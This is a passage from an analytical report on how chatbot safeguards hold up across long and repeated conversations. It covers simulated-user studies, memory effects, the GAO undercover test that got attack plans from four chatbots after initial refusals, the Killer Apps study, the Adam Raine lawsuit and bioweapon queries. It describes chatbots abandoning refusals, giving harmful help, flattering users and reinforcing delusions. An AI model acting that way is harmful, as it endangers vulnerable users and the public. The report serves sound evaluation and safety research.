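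The study included two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Average persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's Sol and Luna lines and was already close to zero in both Claude lines. Gemini Flash's average fell from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because some conversations with the newer version ended on an empty reply. Without conversations that ended this way, the averages were 10.00 and 9.75.

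The statistical tests behind these comparisons treat the 150 conversations as independent, although they come from only 15 openings. If repeated runs of an opening had a correlation of 0.5, the 150 conversations would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The halving in OpenAI's lines is probably large enough to remain statistically significant after that correction, but the small drop for Gemini may not be. Although newer versions did worse on some measures, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 recommended help after the change of subject more often than their predecessors did.

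### The same model in the API and in ChatGPT

Nepal and colleagues sent every message through an application programming interface (API), which lets software exchange messages with a model directly. They also left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to its own product. Most people use the finished product, so they may see different behaviour.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured that difference for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the Instant version of GPT-5. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, studied how far chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. They ran each of 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark with both models, through the API and on the ChatGPT website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants copied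 its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattering, escalating, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming the conversation, redirecting it and referring the user to outside help). They scored each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn, with standard errors for the two overall scores.

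| Behaviour | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 (1.33) | 12.70 (1.48) | 2.26 (0.42) | 1.95 (0.65) |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| All protective behaviours | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.07) | 3.22 (0.66) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| Referral to outside help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, scoring 5.3 points higher on harmful behaviour (95% interval roughly 1.4 to 9.2, treating the two sets of conversations as independent). GPT-5 appeared to behave worse in ChatGPT, but that difference is much less certain. Its harmful score was only 0.3 points higher there, well within the margin of error, and its protective score was 1.8 points lower (interval for the gap about −0.2 to 3.9).

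The API made one model look worse than the product and may have made the other look slightly better, so a laboratory can't correct its API results with a fixed factor. OpenAI's documentation links the tested API models to the ones in ChatGPT, but the product can add its own system prompt and filters, or pass a sensitive conversation to a different model. The same caution applies to the persistence figures, including the one for ChatGPT's default model, which was also measured through the API. The audit covers only two models, tested in 2025, and focuses on delusions, so the gaps it found may not be the same size for refusals of harmful requests.

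Conversation length also affected the comparison. At first, GPT-4o escalated and reinforced delusions far more through the API than in ChatGPT, but the gap had closed by about turn 15, so a five-turn test would have exaggerated the difference.

Similar averages can also come from opposite trends. In ChatGPT, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often, with scores of 0.81 and 0.85. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn four and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. A user who became more distressed during the conversation would have got more referrals from GPT-5 when the user most needed them.

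Results can also depend on when a model is tested. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with those of the original benchmark from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour on the same 14 openings. By October, the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. A tester who had run the API conversations in August and the ChatGPT conversations in October could have mistaken the effect of an update for a difference between the API and the product.

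### Users who come back

Both teams deliberately kept their conversations separate. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next, and Nepal and colleagues sent the model only messages from the current conversation. This makes each conversation easier to interpret but removes the history that a returning user would have.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent the same harmful requests to five models with and without notes from a user's earlier sessions. The users were invented, and their earlier sessions covered harmless subjects such as hobbies, work and future plans. Five memory systems stored the sessions and supplied three notes with each request. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful reply.

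| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Memory raised the rate in all 25 combinations of model and system. To find out why, Guo and colleagues added extra harmless sessions on a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness. On GPT-4o, harmful replies increased mainly for requests related to that theme, so the amount of memory alone doesn't explain the effect. They conclude that harmless memories can make a harmful request appear to have an innocent purpose. Zheng and colleagues had found that harmful replies became more common when users explained a harmless purpose. The stored notes may have had a similar effect without the user explaining anything.

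This is the clearest evidence that earlier sessions can weaken a safeguard, but it doesn't measure sustained compliance. Each test consists of one request and one reply, and the notes contain no earlier refusal or harmful help. The memory systems were also separate software rather than the built-in memory of ChatGPT or Claude.

Other memory experiments measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A memory profile of the user raised excessive agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems and also reports that such systems can increase sycophancy. A model that agrees more might also refuse less, but sycophancy scores don't measure refusals.

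*PersistBench* (2026), a test of the risks of long-term memory, includes cases in which a system should use its memory. Without them, a system could score well by ignoring everything it had stored. Harmless requests serve the same purpose in a test of refusals.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment that does follow simulated users through several sessions. The researchers paired six AI therapists, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, with 15 simulated patients who had alcohol use disorder, and ran 369 sessions, an average of about four for each pairing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients. After every message from the therapist, it updated ten ratings of the patient's state, such as hopelessness and craving, on a scale from 1 to 5.

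Between sessions, a language model wrote an account of the patient's week, adjusted the ratings and decided whether anything had gone wrong, such as a relapse or the patient dropping out of treatment. The next session began from that state. Steenstra and colleagues found several kinds of failure, including therapists that confirmed a patient's delusions and therapists that didn't calm a suicidal crisis. The design can capture harm that builds gradually, which a test of isolated replies would miss. But a relapse in the simulation is a language model's prediction of what a patient would do, and its accuracy depends on how well the model represents real patients.

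*Tailored to you* (2026) had real people use a chatbot over repeated sessions. The chatbot personalised its replies from memory for one group, from a survey for another, and not at all for a control group. Participants' ratings of how appropriate the replies were didn't change over time or differ between the groups, although all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent with each session. These ratings reflect participants' opinions of the replies and can't replace a grader who checks the replies for harmful help.

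*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies harmful tasks that a user splits across separate conversations, and argues for monitoring that connects those conversations. It mainly tests detection, so it doesn't show for how many sessions a chatbot would keep helping a user whose aim was plain.

None of these experiments tests a public chatbot over several sessions with a returning user who has a harmful aim, while also comparing results with memory on and off and grading every reply. There is therefore no experimental estimate of how often a chatbot that helps such a user in one session helps again in a later one, or of whether a refusal stored in memory makes it more likely to refuse again.

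### What simulated users can and can't show

Nearly all of these experiments rely on simulated users. Some follow a fixed script, while others are language models playing a part.

A script gives every chatbot the same messages. Nepal and colleagues used one to test 11 chatbots on 2 September and six newly released ones on 30 September, which let them compare versions. The script branched at only a few fixed points, mainly to decide when the user should stop declining.

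The drawback of a scripted user is that their messages don't respond to what the chatbot says. Most of the chatbots asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, and the user answered with another refusal. A chatbot that asks first and plans to recommend help once it knows more would score badly, even though a real person might have answered. The script's wording can also influence the result. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, but the first scripted refusal had practically invited this by telling the chatbot that the user would rather keep talking to it.

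A user played by a model can respond to what the chatbot writes. In the Princeton audit, Kimi K2 was told to play a trusting person who could be led into delusional thinking but wouldn't start it. The user's messages vary between conversations even though the role stays the same. A chatbot that escalates will probably face a more agitated user on the next turn, so its score reflects both sides of the conversation. This is closer to real use, but it makes small differences between chatbots hard to interpret when each has only 14 conversations.

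Simulated users can also behave in ways no person would. In one conversation with GPT-5, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at a hospital, apparently typing the whole time. Kimi K2 also had instructions never to end the conversation, whereas a real user might leave after an unhelpful reply. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. Chat logs could help, such as those from 19 people who reported psychological harm, studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

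Sheoran and Hao's experiment with simulated patients comes closest to directly comparing users who keep pressing in the same way with users who change tactics. GPT-4.1-mini became clearly less safe only when the simulated patient could choose its own approach. For that chatbot, a script would have been a fair substitute for the first kind of user but would have understated the risk from the second.

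## Undercover tests of public chatbots

In an undercover test, a person uses a public chatbot as an ordinary customer would, without telling the company. The person tests the finished product with all its safeguards, including those that delete replies and suspend accounts. A human tester can also change tactics after each reply, which a scripted user can't. But the company controls the model version, the filters and how the account is treated, and it can change any of them during the test.

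### Four platforms, two scenarios

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran an undercover test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked the agency to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, gives the results.

GAO chose the four platforms based on survey and web traffic data (MeriTalk, 2026). It used two scenarios: an attack with an explosive device meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran one test per platform.

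All four platforms supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. The investigators checked the information through their own research, site visits and interviews with experts. They judged the plans largely viable but didn't claim that an attack would succeed. According to IBTimes UK, they changed some of the checks for safety and left some instructions untested.

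The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, described the two explosives plans as "free of hallucinations". That is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, because only two of the four platforms proposed exact dates, and Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) attributes both to the explosives scenario.

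To avoid helping anyone repeat the tests, GAO withheld its prompts and the details of how it got past the safeguards. It also labelled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

### Refusals, deletions and a suspension

Each platform's safeguards responded at some point. Both platforms in the explosives scenario refused at first and later gave the information, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. In the grid scenario, one platform refused to explain how to acquire materials and then explained it.

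At least three platforms therefore refused something and later provided it. These are overturned refusals only if the investigators got the help in the same conversation, not a new one. A company would want to know whether they had started a new conversation, because firmer refusals within a conversation wouldn't stop someone who does.

Both grid platforms also removed information they had already given, and GAO couldn't establish why. A third company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Since the other two companies ran the grid platforms, that account must have been on one of the two explosives platforms.

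Neither measure stopped GAO from completing its plans. The late suspension might still have hindered a real attacker who came back for more help, but GAO's test ended too early to show this.

### One outcome for each platform

GAO's summary table records outcomes for a whole test: whether each platform gave information that could be used in an attack, and what kind of method it suggested. The table doesn't count requests, refusals, turns or sessions, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for either failure. Calculating the overturned share, O, requires the number of requests that a chatbot first refused, and calculating a rate of sustained compliance requires either the number of harmful requests that followed the first success or the number of sessions in which the investigators tried again.

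FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) draws on a video interview with Walsh that GAO released with the results. Walsh recalled discussing more than 300 of the agency's prompts with one company. According to the company, its model gave harmless answers to about a third of the prompts, refused another third, and for another third redirected the user towards something less harmful.

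Walsh didn't name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its policies. If all these figures describe the same test, ChatGPT refused about 108 times and gave a harmful reply three times.

Even these counts barely narrow the range of possible values for O. If each of the 108 refusals was for a different request, at most three were overturned, and O is no higher than 2.8%. If the investigators repeated the same three requests until each succeeded, every refused request was eventually granted, and O is 100%. To calculate O, someone would have to read the conversations and match each refusal to what happened next.

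The three harmful replies were less than 1% of the total, but GAO still got what it wanted. Walsh acknowledged that the company's breakdown was "almost showing off their safeguards", but pointed out that the safeguards hadn't stopped the investigators. A persistent tester who gets one useful answer after a hundred refusals still has that answer, even though the refusals lower the share of harmful replies.

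The two organisations may also have counted different things. OpenAI applied its own policies to individual responses, while GAO judged the information it had gathered by the end. If investigators built part of the plan from answers that were harmless by themselves, those answers would have contributed to GAO's result without being among the three responses OpenAI counted.

### What one success in one trial supports

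Anthropic objected that the platforms couldn't fairly be compared because they had received different scenarios. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed that the tests didn't support comparisons, included too few trials for statistical significance, and captured a single point in time.

Each platform had one trial and one success. If the true success rate is p, the chance of one success in one trial is also p. A standard 95% confidence interval excludes rates that would produce a result this high less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval for p runs from 2.5% to 100%. The data are therefore compatible with a chatbot that gives in to anywhere from one in forty determined testers to nearly all of them.

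(The 3/n limit for tests with no failures puts the whole 5% allowance for error at one end of the interval. On that convention, the lower bound here would be 5%.)

More trials would narrow the interval quickly. Six successes in six trials would raise the lower bound to 54%, and ten in ten would raise it to 69%. Each trial here is a whole attempt lasting up to 12 hours, during which the tester can send hundreds of messages, so the 2.5% figure does not measure how often a chatbot complies with a single request.

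The four results support a stronger conclusion together than separately. If the average success rate across the four platforms were below about 40%, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding on all of them. This holds even if the platforms differ greatly, because for any given average, four successes are most likely when the rates are equal. The calculation assumes that the tests were independent, which is doubtful if investigators used what they learned on one platform on the next. It also applies only to testers as skilled as GAO's and to these two scenarios.

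Random assignment kept the investigators from giving the harder scenario to a platform they wanted to do well. But because each platform was tested on only one scenario, any difference in how readily two platforms complied could have come from the scenario.

A proper comparison would take a lot of time. If determined testers succeeded against one chatbot 90% of the time and against another 50% of the time, GAO would need about 20 trials of each chatbot on the same scenario to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At up to 12 hours per trial, that could take 240 hours for each chatbot.

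GAO didn't need so many trials for its main finding, because a single successful attempt shows that a chatbot's safeguards can fail. The investigators succeeded at least once on every platform they tried.

### Time to a completed plan

GAO's most widely repeated figure is the 12-hour time limit. Time to a completed plan is a useful measure because it includes delays that a success rate leaves out. If one chatbot refuses for nine hours before complying and another complies after ten minutes, the attack success rate is 100% for both, but the first chatbot's safeguard takes far more effort to overcome.

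Both cases fit the published figure of "under 12 hours," so it can't be used to tell them apart. GAO also notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. If the 325 responses that OpenAI reviewed all came from one test of less than 12 hours, the investigators received at least 27 responses an hour on average. Someone with less practice might have needed longer to decide what to ask next, or might have given up.

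Different failures can also produce the same total time. An investigator could spend ten hours overturning one refusal and then get everything else in a few minutes, or spend the whole period getting small pieces of help from a chatbot that rarely refused. A tester could distinguish the two by recording when the chatbot first refused, when it first gave a harmful reply and when the plan was complete.

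GAO also argued that the chatbots made planning easier by saving time. It acknowledged that the information was not new and that much of it was available online, but estimated that the plans could have taken weeks or months without them, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It added that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

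Anthropic replied that GAO had no baseline for this comparison. Without one, GAO couldn't measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves on what a person could do without it. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered the size of any speed advantage outside the scope of its investigation.

Such a comparison would randomly assign people with similar experience to use either a chatbot or ordinary web search. Both groups would have the same task and time limit, and experts would judge the finished plans without knowing which tool each person had used. Survival curves could also include the people who ran out of time.

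Suppose half the chatbot group finished within 9 hours and half the search group within 15. The chatbot would have saved about six hours, which is a real advantage but much less than weeks. If most of the search group still hadn't finished after 100 hours, GAO's estimate would look much more plausible. The researchers would also have to turn off any AI-written answers in the search engine, or the control group would be using a chatbot too.

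Anthropic's point is relevant to how much harm a failure could cause, but a control group would add nothing to the evidence that the safeguards failed. A chatbot that refuses to give some information and then gives it has reversed its decision, even if the same information is on a website. GAO's claim about weeks and months, however, can't be tested without the control group.

### Where the plans came from

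The investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI argued that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, and asked it to clarify where the details came from. GAO referred OpenAI to additional information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

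GAO's answer is enough to support the finding that ChatGPT gave harmful help, but it doesn't establish how much of the completed plan depended on ChatGPT. For example, if a chatbot had supplied 17 of a plan's 20 necessary parts and an experienced investigator the other three, a beginner might have been stuck without those three. The time needed to complete the plan would also depend partly on the investigator's knowledge.

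A record of where each part came from would resolve this. GAO could give the record to an independent reviewer without publishing it, much as it showed its results to experts to check whether the plans would work.

According to CBS News, Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, though it didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. In its letter, it asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but a company can't fix a specific weakness without finding the conversation that exposed it.

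SpaceXAI objected that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States. The company applies different moderation policies to different users and considers these accounts less risky than free or foreign ones, so the investigators may have met weaker safeguards than other users would. An attacker in the United States could also pay for an account, so the objection is a reason to test several kinds of account rather than to dismiss the result.

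### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several models, which can behave quite differently, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini did in Cisco's multi-turn tests.

To measure its improvement, OpenAI sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind the 325 responses it had reviewed. Astra generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives. According to FedScoop, it refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. No one outside OpenAI checked these results as part of GAO's work.

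The replay is reasonable evidence that Astra handles those requests better. It is much weaker evidence that GAO's investigators would have failed against Astra, because they chose each message after reading the previous reply. A replayed message may answer an objection that the original chatbot raised but Astra did not. Astra's refusal then shows little about what would happen if the investigators read its replies and wrote better messages in response.

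A replay also stops when the recorded messages run out. GAO's investigators kept going after refusals, so where a replay ended in a refusal, they might have tried again. The replay is closer to a static test than a multi-turn test because the attacker can't adapt. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists the two kinds of test under separate headings.

For the replay, OpenAI could have sent each request by itself or after the original conversation, including the older model's replies. A request sent alone loses the context that may have made it succeed. With the original history, the conversation would include refusals and acceptances that Astra hadn't produced. Invented refusals made models less compliant in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so the two methods could give quite different results.

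Three refusals are also a very small sample. If Astra was given each of the three crucial prompts once, and the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on such prompts would extend up to 71%. Running each prompt many times would show whether its refusals were reliable, though only for those three prompts.

An independent group could run a better test by giving the investigators, or people with similar skills, the same scenarios and the same time with both models. This would measure whether Astra makes a determined user fail more often or take longer. An ordinary replay could still be a quick check that an update hasn't brought back a known weakness.

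OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, on 17 November, one day before GAO's results came out. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had made considerable safety improvements since. The objection is fair, but it will apply to almost any undercover test that takes several months to check and publish. GAO could shorten the delay by repeating the same scenarios on current models while it reviews the first results.

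### Counting replies in *Killer Apps*

*Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published in March 2026, tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios about violent attacks. Researchers from the Center, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, posed as 13-year-old users. About 75% of the 720 responses gave help and 12% discouraged the user.

The 720 responses come to 72 per chatbot, or four per chatbot in each scenario. About 540 gave help and about 86 discouraged the user. The second figure is not a count of refusals, because a chatbot can decline a request without trying to talk the user out of violence.

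It is easy to read the main result as "three-quarters of conversations ended in help", but the unit is a response. Suppose the four responses in each combination came from one conversation, for a total of 180 conversations. The 540 helpful responses could then be distributed in very different ways:

| Distribution of the helpful responses | Conversations with any help | Conversations with help in all four responses |
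|---|---|---|
| All four responses in 135 conversations, none in the other 45 | 75% | 75% |
| Three of the four responses in all 180 conversations | 100% | 0% |

Two different cases produce the same headline figure of 75%. In the first, a chatbot either helps throughout or never helps, so its first reply is nearly enough to tell which it will do. In the second, every chatbot helps in every scenario but withholds one answer each time.

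The order of the responses also matters. A chatbot that helps three times and then refuses may have recognised the danger late, while one that refuses first and then helps three times may have abandoned its refusal, but only if the later messages asked for the same thing. If the script moved on to a new question, the chatbot did not reverse its first refusal. A fixed script that never repeats a refused request therefore can't measure O.

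Counting responses also makes the result look more precise than it is. Treating the 720 responses as independent gives a margin of error of about three points. If responses from the same chatbot and scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 720 would provide about as much information as 288 independent ones, and the margin would be about five points. With the same correlation, the margin for a single chatbot that helped 75% of the time would be about 16 points. All ten chatbots also faced the same 18 scenarios, so a different set of scenarios could shift every result in the same direction.

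The 75% is an estimate for users who present themselves as 13-year-olds. The rate for adults could be higher or lower, because a chatbot may apply special safeguards if it knows or suspects that the user is a child. OpenAI lists replies to users under 18 separately in Astra's system card.

### Persistence towards a goal and help along a script

GAO and *Killer Apps* both found that public chatbots gave harmful help, but they tested different things. GAO's investigators pursued a goal and changed their approach when a safeguard blocked them. In *Killer Apps*, researchers followed a script and recorded how often the replies helped.

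| | GAO | *Killer Apps* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 4 | 10 |
| Tester's approach | Adapted to get past safeguards | Followed a fixed script |
| Unit of the main result | A completed test | A response |
| Amount of evidence per chatbot | 1 test | 72 responses |
| Main result | Usable plans from all 4 | Help in about 75% of responses |

Neither the percentages nor the sample sizes show whether GAO or *Killer Apps* found the worse failure. OpenAI found that under 1% of the ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its policies, compared with 75% in *Killer Apps*. The denominators differ because GAO's investigators counted a response for every retry, including failed attempts. A tester who gets nine refusals and then the harmful answer has a harmful response rate of 10%, but has still reached the goal.

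The fixed script makes comparisons easier but may understate the danger from someone who adapts, as GAO's investigators did. Their approach is closer to a determined attacker's, but the result depends heavily on the tester's skill, so another team might not succeed.

To measure overturned refusals, GAO would have to record every request and the order of the replies, identify which messages repeated a refused request, and note where each new conversation began. Its transcripts may already contain most of this. To measure sustained compliance, the investigators would have to keep questioning the chatbot after it first gave usable information, then return in new sessions with the same aim. They would also need to run each scenario several times on every platform and vary whether the chatbot could remember earlier sessions.

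*Killer Apps* would first need to report results for each conversation as well as for each response. To measure O, the researchers would have to add a branch to the script in which the persona repeats a refused request for up to a set number of turns. Where the chatbot helped, the original script could continue unchanged, and the share of later harmful requests that the chatbot fulfilled would measure sustained compliance within the conversation. Measuring it across sessions would require the same persona to return on other days, using an account that the company hasn't closed.

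## Records of real use over days and months

Some people use a chatbot every day for months, and their chat logs can show a safeguard failing over many sessions of real use. But testers don't control what these users ask, the company decides which logs to examine, and the public usually hears of a case only after someone has come to harm.

### Adam Raine's seven months with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) and *First Amended Complaint* both claim wrongful death. The filings give one side's allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

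According to the amended complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts by late autumn. His parents allege that it was giving him information about suicide methods by January 2025 and offered to draft a suicide note in the last week of his life. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats (probably meaning individual messages) a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. By comparison, the longest simulated conversations in Salmani and Lewis's experiment ended at the 51st reply.

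The logs also contain safe replies. The parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025).

Both accounts could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have recommended a crisis line and given harmful help in different replies or in the same one. The published counts don't show how often each happened. The parents count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but a reply that names a suicide hotline adds to the second figure just as a harmful reply does. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in response to a different one of Adam's mentions, then it referred him to help about half the times he mentioned suicide, but we still don't know what else those replies contained.

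Measuring sustained compliance would require finding each request for harmful help and labeling the reply. Overturned refusals would be harder to count, because ChatGPT may rarely have refused outright. The parents allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule requiring outright refusal with an instruction to keep the conversation going without encouraging or enabling self-harm, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

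OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the original lawsuit, instead dates the move to supportive language to early 2023, when the company began training its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer users towards help. On either account, the safe reply by 2025 was often sympathetic, so a grader would have to look for the point where a sympathetic conversation began to include harmful help.

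The amended complaint links the growth in Adam's use to the February change. His log alone can't establish that link, because his distress may have been growing over the same months and he might have used ChatGPT more even without the change.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also accused him of breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around the safeguards. The family blames OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about flattery and safety.

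The order of events matters more here than who was to blame. If ChatGPT refused a request and then granted a disguised version of it in the same conversation, that counts as an overturned refusal, even if Adam broke the terms of use to get it.

### What OpenAI's monitoring flagged

The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored over 50% confidence and 23 over 90%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Over seven months, 377 flags average about 12 a week. A reviewer who saw only the 23 flags over 90% would have read about one every nine days.

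If these figures are right, the classifier often detected the danger, but OpenAI took no action that stopped the harmful replies. The classifier may have missed the danger in the last photograph Adam sent. According to Courthouse News, his parents say the photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool for classifying text and images. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's own filters gave it the same score. A classifier that checks a picture without the earlier conversation can miss a danger that months of messages make obvious. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked.

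A flag also does not mean that anyone at OpenAI read the message. In the same statement, the company described a human review team for users planning to harm others. For self-harm, it described trained replies and automatic blocking, and said that it did not refer these cases to the police because it wanted to protect users' privacy.

### Long conversations and later changes

The August statement also includes OpenAI's clearest admission about long conversations, which is that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. A spokesperson also acknowledged that the protections might not have worked as intended if Adam's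 chats went on for a long time, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*.

OpenAI can check this claim against real logs and has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, so the admission is good evidence that the decline occurs outside simulations. But the company did not say how often the decline happens or after how many messages. It also said it was researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

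By then, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer inadequate replies in mental health emergencies. A later update raised the share of acceptable replies in tests about suicide from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI also reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The meaning of that figure depends on whether OpenAI counted replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 92% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, compared with 5% if 95% of whole conversations are safe.

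The safety summaries that OpenAI announced in May 2026 address the problem of separate conversations. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score suggests that some summaries contain errors, which could make ChatGPT too cautious with a harmless user or not cautious enough with someone at risk. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

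These results all come from OpenAI's own tests. To find out whether someone who uses ChatGPT for months is now safer, the company would have to compare real logs from before and after the changes.

### Users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). People familiar with the matter told the Journal that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate".

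The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. "Hundreds" refers to the people who asked, not to those who received such instructions. Pearl's summary dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's covers requests made since then.

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Some poisons may require much less work than a biological weapon, so a single harmful answer could be enough.

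OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it contacts law enforcement when it considers a threat credible, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. For the users who received instructions, the bans came only after the refusals and filters had failed.

The bans alone don't show how quickly OpenAI acted. It might have closed an account an hour after ChatGPT's first harmful answer, or weeks after. A useful record would give the dates of the first harmful reply and the ban, the number of harmful replies between them, and whether ChatGPT had refused at first. Pearl reports that the Journal described ChatGPT as giving instructions "patiently", which suggests exchanges of several turns, but the published reports don't give the number of turns.

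Bans also bias any later measurement. OpenAI is most likely to ban the users whose requests look most dangerous, so those users are underrepresented among the accounts that remain open.

The Journal's account also suggests that OpenAI was under pressure to limit refusals. The Decoder says executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because that could block health researchers. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic replies after the release.

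### Refused users who came back

A company's misuse reports could show whether users return after a refusal, because investigators can follow an account over time. The best example in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending messages for a while.

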